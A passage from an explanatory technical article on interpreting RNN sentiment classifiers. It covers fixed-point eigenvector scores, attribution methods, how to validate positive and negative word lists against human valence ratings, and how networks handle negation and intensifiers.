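An eigenvector has no natural length or sign. If r₁ is a right eigenvector, so are 2r₁ and −r₁, and the same is true of l₁. The input projection can't be interpreted until a researcher chooses the length and sign.

The condition l₁·r₁ = 1 sets the scale of l₁ relative to r₁. If each vector were scaled to length 1 separately, l₁ in the example would become (0.857, 0.514), and the word that moves the state by exactly 1 along the line would get an input projection of 0.857 rather than 1. Under the condition, doubling r₁ halves l₁, so the lasting score stays the same. The input projection does halve, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues fix its scale by giving r₁ a length of 1.

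The sign of r₁ still has to be chosen. Software that computes eigenvectors may return r₁ at one fixed point and −r₁ at its neighbour, which would give "delicious" a positive input projection at the first and a negative one at the second. Requiring w·r₁ to be above zero prevents this, and a positive input projection then always means a lasting push towards "positive". The lasting score doesn't need this rule, because flipping both eigenvectors changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same.

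The lasting score is also easier to compare across networks because it is measured in logits. The input projection is a distance in the hidden state, and the same distance can change one network's prediction a lot and another's only a little. The effect of a given distance can vary even within a single network, because w·r₁ can change along a curved line.

### Positive, negative and neutral words in the 2019 networks

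Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed J^inp x and the input projection for words they had sorted into positive, negative and neutral by their bag-of-words weights. They plotted J^inp x at three fixed points of the LSTM trained on Yelp. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects.

In the trained LSTM, the left eigenvector l₁ pointed along the direction that separated the positive words from the negative ones, so the difference between them entered the mode with the longest memory. A network could respond very differently to "great" and "awful" and still lose the difference within a few tokens if it lay in directions orthogonal to l₁.

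They then averaged the input projection over 100 words of each kind at every fixed point. Along the whole line, the average was close to zero for neutral words, while positive and negative words had larger averages with opposite signs. So the network still responds to praise after a review has become very favourable. The other networks gave much the same result, again except for the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp.

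Each value in the histogram is an average over 100 words, so the spread shows how the fixed points differ, not how the words differ. Two groups can have clearly separate averages even if many individual words overlap. The plots of J^inp x show individual words, but only at a few fixed points and in two dimensions. The paper also reports the input projection without multiplying it by w·r₁. It infers the effect on the output from the alignment of r₁ with the line and of the line with the readout. This is good evidence for the direction of a word's lasting effect, but it doesn't give the effect's size in logits.

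### Why the last words of a review count for more

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that immediate and lasting effects also differ in a real network, their GRU trained on Yelp. When a positive or negative word enters, the logit jumps and then falls back over about 50 tokens to a smaller, steady value. They found the same pattern across a large set of words by dividing each word's steady value by its initial one.

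Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the temporary part to two modes of the recurrent Jacobian at a typical fixed point, with time constants of 19.57 and 6.63 tokens. After 50 tokens, about 8% of the slower mode remains and practically none of the faster one, which fits the observed decay. Both modes had large projections onto the readout, and removing either from the linearized network strongly changed the immediate effect of positive and negative words. When they removed both modes from the real network's hidden state and tested it on "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful", the temporary part shrank or vanished.

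In the sum over modes, these words have a lasting term plus two temporary terms with the same sign. All three terms are still present when the network makes its prediction if the word is near the end of a review, but only the lasting term remains if it is in the middle. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that the network emphasises roughly the last 20 tokens. That is about 11% of the words in a Yelp review of average length, so the lasting score is the better guide to what most words contribute.

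To see whether the emphasis helps, they added 50 padding tokens to the end of every review, which gives the temporary effects time to die out. Accuracy fell by 0.05% on the test set and 0.2% on the training set, or 20 and 1,000 reviews. The test result is weak evidence, because padding probably corrected some labels as well as spoiling others, and if it changed more than about 100 in all, a net loss of 20 could easily be chance. The training drop is too large to be chance, but the readout was trained on states that still contained the temporary effects, so some of the drop may come from the mismatch with the padded states. Either way, the temporary effects hardly change the labels of whole reviews, though they are obvious in the logits of single words.

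*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) later reported a more elaborate version of the same gap between first and final effects in a different task. Hawes and Nolan trained networks to find a reward by adding up their own speed over time. When the researchers changed the speed for a single step, the network's estimate of its location was wrong at first and returned to the right value one step later. Scoring the input by its immediate effect would therefore have misjudged what the network went on to store. The correction depended on many weak patterns of connectivity, and the error remained when the researchers kept only the two strongest patterns before the correcting step. These patterns come from a decomposition of the weights, so they are not the eigenvectors of a Jacobian.

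### Attribution methods

The scores so far describe a word that the network receives while at rest. Attribution methods instead start from a real text and assign each word a share of the network's prediction.

The simplest of them use gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the final logit with respect to word t is

w·J^rec_T … J^rec_{t+1} J^inp_t

where T is the last step and each Jacobian belongs to the state and word at its own step. Multiplying this by x_t gives a score called gradient × input. If we replace all these Jacobians with those at a single fixed point, we get w·(J^rec)^k J^inp x, the quantity from which the lasting score comes. Gradient × input is therefore the same kind of calculation along the path that the network actually took. It includes the influence of the surrounding words, but as a linear approximation it can be wrong about what would happen if the word were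 absent.

Some researchers square the gradient instead, which discards the sign. The resulting score can identify words to which the prediction is sensitive, but not whether they make a class more or less likely. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, tested this method on an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes. The words with the highest squared-gradient scores for "very positive" included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

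Their alternative is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts with the network's final score for one class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every word has a share, called its relevance. When a unit adds up its inputs, LRP divides the unit's relevance among them in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 6 adds contributions of 4 and −1 to get 3, the two inputs receive 8 and −2. LSTMs also multiply signals by gates, and for these products Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The gate still has an indirect effect, because it determines how large the signal is afterwards. But a word that mainly acts by opening or closing a gate for other words gets no relevance for that effect.

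LRP also provides evidence about why endings might matter. Arras and colleagues divided sentences of 19 words or more into ten equal parts and added up the relevance in each. For every class except "neutral", most of the relevance fell in the second half. A general preference for recently read words would not produce this pattern, because one of the network's two LSTMs reads the sentence backwards. They suggest that reviewers tend to put strong judgements at the end. For "neutral", the relevance was concentrated on the words each LSTM had read last, which looks more like a preference for recent words.

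Contextual decomposition takes a different approach to words that depend on each other. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split the hidden state of an LSTM at every step into two parts:

h_t = β_t + γ_t

The vector β_t (not a bag-of-words weight) holds the contribution of the chosen word or phrase alone, and γ_t holds everything that involves other words. The score is the readout applied to β_T at the end of the text. To split a nonlinear function such as tanh, the method averages each input's contribution over the possible orders of adding the inputs. With two inputs of 1, the first one added raises tanh from 0 to 0.76 and the second raises it to 0.96, so each input gets the average of 0.76 and 0.20, or 0.48. When the network multiplies two sums, the method expands the product and assigns to γ the terms that mix the phrase with other words.

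In one example from the contextual decomposition paper, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative as a whole. Gradient-based scores and occlusion, which replaces a word with zeros and measures the change in the prediction, rated "favorite" as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. This makes it the attribution method most similar to scoring a word at a fixed point, where earlier words can't affect the score.

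The two scores can still differ. After the phrase, contextual decomposition counts part of the forget gate's effect as an interaction. If later words help preserve a memory, the share they preserve goes into γ, whereas the lasting score counts everything that remains. Murdoch and colleagues also leave the output gate undivided, so other words can still affect β through it. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method is only approximate, and that dividing credit between a word and its interactions is another source of error.

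The table summarises where each score comes from.

| Score | Where it is taken | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate score | A fixed point, at the step of the word | Later changes and the surrounding text |
| Lasting score | A fixed point, after fast effects have faded | Temporary effects, curvature and the surrounding text |
| Gradient × input | The states visited in one text | Curvature |
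| Occlusion | The end of one text, with and without the word | Any separation of the word from its interactions |
| LRP | The states visited in one text, working backwards | Credit that would pass through gates |
| Contextual decomposition | The end of one text | Interactions with other words |

### Testing the attribution scores

Attribution methods are hard to judge because nobody knows the true contribution of a word in a trained network. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit on arithmetic, where the true contribution of each input is known. Each sequence contained two relevant numbers among distractors. Fifty networks learned to add the two numbers, and fifty learned to subtract the second from the first.

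On addition, gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and the 2017 version of LRP all gave scores that correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers. On subtraction, where the correct correlations are 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, only gradient × input and LRP came close. Contextual decomposition had correlations of −0.26 and −0.50. Occlusion did well on the first number but reached only −0.69 on the second. Arras and colleagues think that saturated gates may have made contextual decomposition's linear split inaccurate, and that occlusion did poorly because the networks had always received two numbers in training.

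Subtraction requires remembering the order of the inputs, unlike addition. Sentiment classification is mostly like addition, so the failures on subtraction may matter little for most words but a good deal for phrases such as "not bad".

Arras and colleagues also removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, starting with those that most supported the correct class. They scaled the resulting loss of accuracy so that random removal scored 0 and removal guided by a version of occlusion scored 100. LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient × input 66. The scale favours occlusion, which is itself a deletion test, but LRP and contextual decomposition came close without that advantage. Gradient × input did well on arithmetic but much worse here, so a method that works on a simple task may not work as well on language.

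Murdoch and colleagues had used another test, the correlation between a method's word scores and the coefficients of a logistic regression. Contextual decomposition reached 0.76 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, against 0.51 for occlusion and 0.38 for gradients. On Yelp it reached 0.52 but was not the best method. Arras and colleagues object that the regression ignores context, while an LSTM can use it. A method that correctly reported how the LSTM treats "favorite" after "used to be" would score lower on this test as a result. The objection is weaker for scores taken at a fixed point, since these also ignore context.

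### How the choice of coordinates matters

A researcher also has to choose which numbers to treat as the state. In a vanilla RNN, these can be each unit's summed input (its "activation") or its value after the nonlinear function (its "activity"). Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) work out how the two are related in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*.

Let W be the recurrent weights, u the input to the units, and D a diagonal matrix with the slope of the nonlinear function for each unit at the fixed point. The linearized networks are

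activations: Δa_t = WD Δa_{t−1} + u_t

activities: Δh_t = DW Δh_{t−1} + Du_t

The matrices WD and DW have the same eigenvalues because Δh = DΔa turns one path into the other. Their right eigenvectors differ by a factor of D and their left eigenvectors by its inverse, so the product l·r is the same for both matrices.

Suppose the numbers in the two-unit example describe activities, and the slopes are 0.5 for the first unit and 1 for the second. For activations, the recurrent matrix is then [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.5]], with r₁ = (1, 0) and l₁ = (1, 1.2). The word with effect (0, 1) now has an input projection of 1.2, twice as large as before. But the readout also changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), so the lasting score is still 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the immediate score is still 0.

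So the immediate and lasting scores do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the input projection does once r₁ is scaled to length 1. Any measure based on angles also depends on the coordinates, including the overlap between r₁ and the main direction of the line. Such overlaps are informative when they are very high, but their exact values depend on the coordinates as much as on the network.

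The choice of coordinates matters more when a researcher compares contexts. Suppose an earlier input changes the slopes in D. In activity coordinates, the effect of the next input is Du, so it changes too. In activation coordinates, the effect is always u, and the context affects only the recurrent matrix and the readout. Pagan and colleagues note that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo worked with activities, which is why they could observe context changing the input Jacobian. Linearizing the activations of a vanilla RNN would show no such change, even though the network's predictions would be identical.

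## Word lists as evidence

A word's immediate or lasting score measures its valence by its effect on the network. To show that a network responds differently to praise and complaint, a researcher also needs words that count as positive or negative by some other standard. Researchers usually choose groups of positive, negative and neutral words, score every word at one or more fixed points, and check whether the groups separate. The conclusions that a separation supports depend largely on where the words came from.

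### Classifier weights, lexicons and human ratings

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used bag-of-words weights to pick their 100 words of each kind. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took the words with the 100 largest and 100 most negative weights and measured how a word such as "not" changes the network's response to each one.

Both papers mention fitting this classifier separately, but neither identifies the reviews used. They were probably the network's own training set, since both papers also report a bag-of-words model's accuracy on each dataset. If so, the same labels influenced both the word list and the network.

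A researcher could instead use an opinion lexicon, a hand-compiled list of opinion words. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes several, including Hu and Liu's list of about 6,800 terms from customer reviews and the MPQA lexicon of about 8,000 terms, which separates strong from weak opinion words. Computer programs generate some similar-looking lists. *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019) contrasts hand-made lists with one of 16,862 words whose scores measure how strongly each word is associated with an emotion in a collection of tweets. Such a list has much the same limitations as regression weights, though at least it comes from different texts.

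Psychologists have also collected ratings of individual words, known as norms. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) extended an earlier set of 1,034 words. (A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "sing" also stands for "sang" and "singing".) Residents of the United States were asked to rate how happy or unhappy they felt while reading each word, giving their first reaction. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings.

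The largest set is the NRC VAD (valence, arousal and dominance) Lexicon. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes the first version, which used best–worst scaling, in which raters pick the most and least positive items from a small group. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases, rated on a seven-point scale. The new raters had to say what feelings a term is often associated with and choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with.

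| List | Size | Value of each term |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words weights (Yelp, 2020) | about 90,000 words | Any number, from review labels |
| Hu and Liu | about 6,800 terms | Positive or negative |
| MPQA | about 8,000 terms | Strongly or weakly positive or negative |
| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 lemmas | 1 to 9, average rating |
| NRC VAD v2 | 44,928 words and 10,073 phrases | −1 to 1, from human judgements |

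To measure reliability, both groups randomly split each word's raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The correlation for valence was .914 for Warriner and colleagues and .99 for the new NRC lexicon, even though the NRC lexicon had only about eight ratings per word. Part of the difference is probably due to the NRC question, which asked what most speakers think, since people should agree more about that than about their own feelings. Both groups also raised reliability by excluding people who disagreed. Mohammad discarded the work of anyone who scored below 80% on control questions with preset answers, while Warriner and colleagues were more lenient and removed sets of ratings that barely correlated with the average.

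High reliability means that similar raters would give similar numbers again, but those numbers may still not fit restaurant reviews. "Joke" has a rating of 7.88 out of 9 in the older norms, close to "kitten" and "free", but a reviewer who writes that the service was a joke is complaining.

### What a count can and cannot distinguish

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a word appears in 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. Its log-odds are

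ln(80/20) = ln 4 = 1.39

This number is the same whether the word is "delicious" or the name of a popular film director. People would rate "delicious" as pleasant on its own. The director's name may have no rating, since Mohammad removed common names of people and cities from the words he added in 2025. A network with one-hot inputs can distinguish words only by their patterns of occurrence, so it can be expected to respond positively to both.

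A regression weight accounts for the other words that appear with a word, so the director's name may get a smaller weight if it tends to appear alongside "masterpiece". But the name keeps a positive weight if it helps predict the label even when the other words are known. The regression therefore doesn't distinguish words that express an opinion from words that accompany one.

The balance of the collection also matters. If it had twice as many positive reviews as negative ones, even a neutral word would appear in twice as many positive reviews, and the corrected log-odds would be 1.39 − ln 2 = 0.69. Chance is a bigger problem. For a word that appears in 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly √(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25, which gives a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.88. A word that appears in 8 positive reviews and 2 negative ones also has log-odds of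 1.39, but its interval runs from −0.16 to 2.94, so it might not be positive.

### The circularity objection

When a list comes from regression weights, a sceptic can argue that the separation was bound to happen:

1. A word is on the positive list because its presence predicts a positive label.
2. The researchers trained the network to predict the same labels, or labels of the same kind.
3. A network can predict these labels accurately only if words that predict a positive label tend to raise the logit and words that predict a negative label tend to lower it.
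4. An accurate network will therefore separate the two lists, whatever the words mean.

A thought experiment supports the conclusion. Suppose we replaced every word in the reviews with a nonsense string, always using the same string for the same word, and trained a new network with one-hot inputs. The data would be identical except for the names of the words, so the regression would pick the same items and the network would separate them just as well. A person reading the nonsense strings could not tell which group was positive without checking the labels.

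Premise 3 is the weakest. It is plausible for a word's average effect on real reviews, but the 2019 study measured a narrower quantity, the input projection at a fixed point. Accuracy does not guarantee a separation in that projection. The vanilla RNN trained on Yelp classified about 93% of reviews correctly but did not show the clean pattern found in the other networks.

This also supports the best reply to the objection. Maheswaranathan and colleagues wanted to know where the network represents evidence about the label, so they needed words that carry such evidence. They found that the difference between positive and negative words enters the slowest mode, which answers that question. Words chosen by human ratings would have made a worse test. If "joke" and "kitten" were on the positive list, a weak separation might only mean that people's ratings are a poor guide to restaurant reviews.

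The reply doesn't support the further claim that the network has learned which words people find positive. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that the valence of a word "strongly correlates" with its input projection. But they defined valence by regression weights, so both the valence and the projection were fitted to labels. Readers could easily mistake the correlation for a finding about human judgements.

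Fitting the list to reviews that the network never received would remove one form of circularity. Suppose 10,000 neutral words each appear in 10 reviews, with positive and negative equally likely. About 550 of them will appear in at least 8 positive reviews by chance. A penalty on large weights, like the one Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tuned for their baseline models, keeps most such words off the list. If the network learned from the same reviews, any that remain will probably also push it in the positive direction, because it learned from the same chance associations. Separate reviews would have different chance associations. Premises 1 and 2 still hold, however, because the labels are of the same kind.

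### Extreme words

A test of the 100 highest and 100 lowest weights out of 90,000 covers about 0.2% of the vocabulary. A weak overall relation can look strong in such a sample.

For example, suppose list weights and network scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of only 0.3, so the weights explain 9% of the variance in the scores. The top 100 words have an average weight about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Their average network score is then 0.3 × 3.3, or about 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the bottom 100 average about 1 below. If we draw one word from each group, the one from the top 100 has the higher score 93% of the time. If we draw two words from the whole vocabulary, the one with the higher weight has the higher score only 60% of the time.

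Averages separate the two groups even more sharply. In this example, the average of 100 words has a standard error of about 0.1, so the group averages are nearly 15 standard errors apart. A histogram of averages, such as the one in the 2019 paper, could show no overlap even if the weights were poor predictors of valence for most words. The actual correlation in these networks may well be much higher than 0.3, but the published results don't show it. Real weights also don't follow a bell curve exactly, and a distribution with longer tails would exaggerate the separation further.

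Fixing this takes little computation, because the product w·J^inp already contains an immediate score for every word and the lasting scores need only one left eigenvector per fixed point. A researcher can compute all the scores and report their Spearman's rank correlation with the regression weights. This correlation depends only on the order of the words, so a few large values don't dominate it. Reporting it separately for common and rare words would help, because noise in the weights of rare words will lower the overall figure.

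Warriner and colleagues found that raters agree more about very positive and very negative words than about words near the middle of the scale. A test restricted to extreme words therefore uses the most reliable ratings, but its result may not hold for other words. A word can also get a middling average because some people rate it high and others low. Ratings of swear words and sexual terms varied unusually widely compared with those of other words with similar averages, so a researcher who wants neutral words should check the spread as well as the mean.

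### Frequency and neutral words

A word can have a regression weight near zero for at least two reasons. "The" appears in nearly every review and hardly distinguishes positive from negative ones. A word that appears in only three reviews gives the regression too little evidence to move the word's weight far from zero, especially with a penalty on large weights. The vocabulary contains far more of these rare words than common ones like "the". Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report how they selected 100 neutral words from the many candidates.

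Word frequency matters because training changes the network's response to a word mostly through the reviews that contain it. With one-hot inputs, each word has its own column of input weights, which receives an error signal only when the word appears. The column for a very rare word stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. The word then has little effect on the state because it was trained too little, whether or not its content is neutral. If the neutral list consists mainly of rare words and the positive and negative lists of common ones, part of the difference between the lists will be due to frequency.

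To remove this difference, a researcher can match each positive or negative word with a neutral word that appears about equally often in the training reviews. Frequencies from general English are a poor substitute. Half of the words in the Warriner norms occur 87 times or fewer in a 50-million-word corpus of film and television subtitles, but some of them, such as food words, may be common in Yelp reviews.

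Matching the positive and negative lists for word frequency is also worthwhile. More frequent words get more training, so a difference in size between the two groups' scores could reflect how often reviewers use the words. But frequency alone can't explain the more important part of the 2019 finding, that the two groups move the state in opposite directions.

### Words that belong to the domain

Some words predict the label without having much sentiment of their own. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo mention "stars" among the valence words for their Yelp network. The word's sentiment depends almost entirely on the number before it, as in "zero stars" and "five stars", and reviewers who use it are often repeating the rating that the researchers turned into the label. A network that relies on "stars" has learned something useful about Yelp, but we can infer little from this about how it handles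 descriptions of food or service.

One way to reduce the problem is to fit a regression to each of two collections and keep only words whose weights have the same sign in both. A list based on Yelp and IMDB should retain "awful" and "excellent". It would probably lose "delicious", which expresses an opinion but is rare in film reviews, so the test becomes more general but leaves out much of what people write about restaurants. It may also keep "stars", because film reviewers give stars too. Removing rating words by hand is a crude but direct solution, and researchers can report the results with and without them.

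Using human norms automatically excludes some domain words, but it also includes words such as "joke", whose ordinary sense differs from their sense in reviews. In his questionnaire, Mohammad told raters to consider a word's predominant sense, which makes the ratings more consistent but less suited to texts where another sense is more common.

### Comparing a list with chance

The two studies compare the geometry of the hidden states and the results of the deletion experiments with chance, but they don't do this for the word lists. Neither paper reports how far apart the groups of words would be along a random direction or in an untrained network.

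Even a direction that has nothing to do with memory would often separate the average positive word from the average negative word. Suppose a state has 256 units, the average effects of positive and negative words are a distance of 10 apart, and individual words scatter around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along a random direction, the gap between the averages is typically about 10/√256, or 0.6. With 100 words in each group, the standard error of this gap is 0.14, so the gap exceeds two standard errors in about two out of three random directions, though individual words would overlap heavily. The gap along the left eigenvector l₁ should be much closer to 10, and a researcher could show this by plotting it against the gaps along a few thousand random directions of the same length.

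Comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the separation comes from training. If the untrained network's input weights are random, the words on each list have nothing in common in the network, so the group averages should differ only by chance. But if it starts with word vectors from another model, the groups may already be well separated, and the contribution of sentiment training is the improvement over this starting point. It also helps to shuffle the group labels among the words, which shows how large a gap to expect from 100 arbitrary words.

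These checks are needed despite the large number of fixed points in the 2019 histogram, because every value comes from the same 300 words. Resampling the words would show whether the result holds for other words.

### Testing on new words

A word list is much less informative if the researcher uses it both to choose a direction and to test that direction. With 200 words and a 256-dimensional state, some direction will perfectly separate the positive words from the negative ones even if those labels were assigned at random, as long as no word's effect is an exact linear combination of the others'. One of the four predictions that Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived from the line attractor hypothesis is that positive and negative words should have linearly separable effects along some dimension. This is a weak test of the hypothesis, because almost any network would pass it with so few words.

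Their main result avoids the problem because they computed l₁ from the recurrent Jacobian without using the list. A researcher who instead takes the direction from the average positive word to the average negative one should test it on words that were not used to choose it. The same applies to choosing a fixed point, a threshold or a number of modes because it separates the words well.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say their results do not depend on the particular probe words, but they give no figures for other lists. Even thorough tests with other lists would not answer the circularity objection if all those lists came from the same regression.

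The test words should also be reasonably unrelated to the training words. Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*. They trained regressions to predict the NRC VAD ratings from the vectors of twelve text encoders, models that turn a word or sentence into a vector. The lexicon contains families such as "pleasure", "pleasures" and "pleasurable", as well as near-synonyms such as "calm" and "peaceful". If a random split puts "pleasure" in the training set and "pleasurable" in the test set, a regression can do well just by copying the rating of the nearest training word.

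To prevent this, they used WordNet, a database of word senses, to link words with similar meanings, and kept each cluster of linked words within one part of the data. The best encoder then accounted for about 68% of the variance in the ratings of new words, or 64% with a linear regression. These figures cover valence, arousal and dominance together, and come from text encoders, not recurrent networks trained on sentiment. The method would also work for a recurrent network's word list. A network with one-hot inputs starts with no link between "delicious" and "deliciously", but the two words appear in similar reviews and will probably end up with similar effects.

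### A test with two predictors

Label counts and human ratings usually agree, so a network that follows one will also appear to follow the other. To distinguish them, a researcher can score many words in the network and fit

s = c + p·a + q·v + k·ln f + error

Here s is a word's immediate or lasting score, a is its log-odds by label, v is its human rating and f is its frequency in the training reviews. The coefficient p measures how the score changes with the log-odds among words with the same rating and frequency, and q measures how it changes with the rating among words with the same log-odds and frequency. If we rescale s, a and v to have a standard deviation of 1, we can compare p and q.

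Leaving frequency aside, suppose that network scores have a correlation of 0.6 with log-odds and 0.45 with human ratings, and that log-odds and ratings have a correlation of 0.7. Then

p = (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.45)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.56

q = (0.45 − 0.7 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.06

The regression shows that almost all of the 0.45 correlation could come from the labels, so the correlation alone is not good evidence that the network has learned something close to human valence.

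The possible outcomes support different conclusions:

- If p is well above zero and q is near zero, the scores follow the labels and match human ratings only as far as the labels do. This is the result to expect from a network with one-hot inputs and no other training.
- If both are above zero, the ratings predict something about the scores that the counts miss. This could come from word vectors trained on other text, but noise in the counts has to be ruled out first.
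- If q is above zero and p is near zero, the scores follow human ratings even where these conflict with the labels. This would be very surprising in a network trained only to predict labels, and a mistake in the counts would be the first thing to look for.
- If both are near zero, the score probably misses the way the network uses words. For instance, the effect might appear several tokens later, in which case the immediate score would be the wrong measure.

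Noise can easily produce the second outcome. For example, a network's scores might follow the true association between words and labels perfectly, and that association might have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. If the log-odds come from a small separate sample and have a correlation of only 0.8 with the true association, the regression gives p = 0.59 and q = 0.37. Human ratings get a substantial coefficient even though the network used only labels, because the ratings carry information about the true association that the noisy counts miss.

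Counting words in the training reviews creates the opposite bias, because the network learned from the same chance variation that affects the counts, which makes p too high. Both problems shrink for common words. For a word that appears in 800 positive and 200 negative reviews, the standard error of the log-odds is only 0.08, so the test should start with words at least this frequent. Repeating the test with regression weights instead of log-odds would show whether the result depends on which other words tend to appear in the same reviews.

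The most useful words are those for which the two predictors, human ratings and log-odds, disagree. "Joke" should have a high rating but negative log-odds on Yelp, while "evil" might have a low rating but positive log-odds in some collections of film reviews. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard errors of p and q are 1.4 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated, and at 0.9 they are 2.3 times as large. Adding a few hundred words for which the predictors disagree could therefore improve the test more than adding thousands of words like "great". The 2019 and 2020 studies don't compare their networks' scores with human ratings, so their published results can't show which outcome holds.

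### Human ratings and models without sentiment labels

More recent work often starts from human ratings. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes its valence scores from the Warriner norms, and *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance as reference axes in a space of word vectors. Both concern models trained on large amounts of general text without sentiment labels, so premise 2 of the circularity objection does not apply in its original form. The text still reflects how people use positive and negative words.

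*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) combines human ratings with several of the missing controls. It covers six versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of transformer language models. For each of 171 emotions, Hollowell averaged a model's internal activations over stories that depict the emotion and subtracted the average over all the stories. He then removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. He thinks these directions mostly reflect word frequency, length and formatting, though he did not measure what they contain.

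The main axis of the resulting vectors correlated at .71 to .78 with human valence ratings for the 45 emotions that had them. In every model, the correlation passed a test against 5,000 random shuffles. Hollowell also built vectors from the embedding table alone, the fixed list of word vectors that a model looks up before any other computation. These already correlated at .48 to .51 with the ratings. If a study had reported only the full model's correlation, it would have attributed to the later layers valence information that was partly present in the input.

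Hollowell gives a standard deviation of .003 for each valence correlation, but this covers only the choice of stories. With 45 words, a correlation of .72 has a 95% interval from about .54 to .84. As with the histogram over fixed points in the 2019 study, the small standard deviation shows that the result is stable for these words, but testing how well it holds for others would require a longer list.

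## Negation, intensifiers and other effects of context

An immediate or lasting score gives each word a fixed value, so it cannot explain how a network processes "not bad". If the network only added up scores, "not" would contribute the same amount to "not good" and "not bad". A negative contribution would correctly lower "good", but it would also make "not bad" worse than "bad". A fixed score also fails for "extremely", which should make "good" more positive and "bad" more negative.

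Sun, Li and Lu (2023) showed in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* that a model can learn to treat "not" as a negative word. In their training data, which came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and included labelled phrases, "not" appeared in 2,086 negative examples and 813 positive ones. Their simple self-attention model, which takes a weighted sum of single-word scores, therefore learned a negative score for "not". Adding "not" before a positive adjective correctly lowered the total, but adding it before a negative adjective lowered the total further. A model that multiplies the representations of neighbouring words did better on the negative adjectives. A low score for "not good" is therefore weak evidence that a model handles negation, since "not" alone can produce it, and "not bad" is a harder test.

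To test whether recurrent networks use word order, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each Yelp test review, which keeps every word but breaks up phrases. The gated networks' accuracy fell by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model. The vanilla RNN did about as well on shuffled reviews as on the originals.

The 4% loss from shuffling probably overstates what context adds. The GRU normally beats the bag of words by only about two points on Yelp, so losing four puts it slightly below the bag of words. One likely reason is that a network that has learned to respond to "not" applies that response to whatever words follow in the shuffled text, and so makes mistakes that a bag of words cannot make.

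### A toy language with two modifiers

To see how a network might implement these effects, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first studied the GRU they had trained on a tiny invented language. Besides ordinary words such as "good" (value 1), "the" (0) and "bad" (−1), the language had an intensifier, which doubled the value of the next word, and a negator, which reversed the sign of the next four.

Each review was 50 randomly chosen words. The network had to output the correct running total after every word, which gave it much more detailed feedback than one label per review. It learned to count "extremely good" as +2 and "not the the good" as −1.

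The trained network had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while the modifiers pushed it off the line. If h^mod is the state just after a modifier, the effect of the next word x on the logit is approximately

w·J^inp(h^mod, 0) x

This is the linear form of the immediate score, with the input Jacobian evaluated at the displaced state instead of at a fixed point. "Good" has a different effect after "not" because the network is in a different state when it processes the word.

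The displacement lasted one step for "extremely" and four for "not", as the rule required. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo linearized the network around nearby fixed points to find the modes responsible. The displacement from "extremely" was mainly along a mode that decays almost immediately, while the displacement from "not" was along a pair of modes that oscillate as they decay. When they removed the fast mode's component from the state after "extremely", the word no longer changed the effect of "bad". Removing the oscillating pair's components likewise stopped "not" from changing the effect of "bad", even when neutral words separated the two.

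### How a displaced state can reverse a word

Suppose a word with a small value v adds 3v to the logit through one tanh unit and subtracts 2v through another, with each amount multiplied by the slope of that unit's tanh curve. The slope is close to 1 when the unit is near zero and falls towards 0 as the unit saturates. A modifier can change the word's effect on the logit by moving the units to parts of their curves with different slopes.

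| State before the word | Slope of unit 1 | Slope of unit 2 | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 1 | 1 | 3v − 2v = v |
| After "extremely" | 1 | 0.5 | 3v − v = 2v |
| After "not" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6v − 1.6v = −v |

Neither modifier depends on which word comes next. "Not" reverses the effect of any following word that enters through these two units, whether the word is positive or negative. In a GRU, a displaced state can also change the gates, which gives the network more ways to produce the same result.

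### Finding modifiers in the Yelp network

Nobody had labelled the modifiers in the Yelp reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo needed a way to find them. They started the GRU at a point h* on the line, fed it one word to reach h^mod, and calculated how much the input Jacobian had changed:

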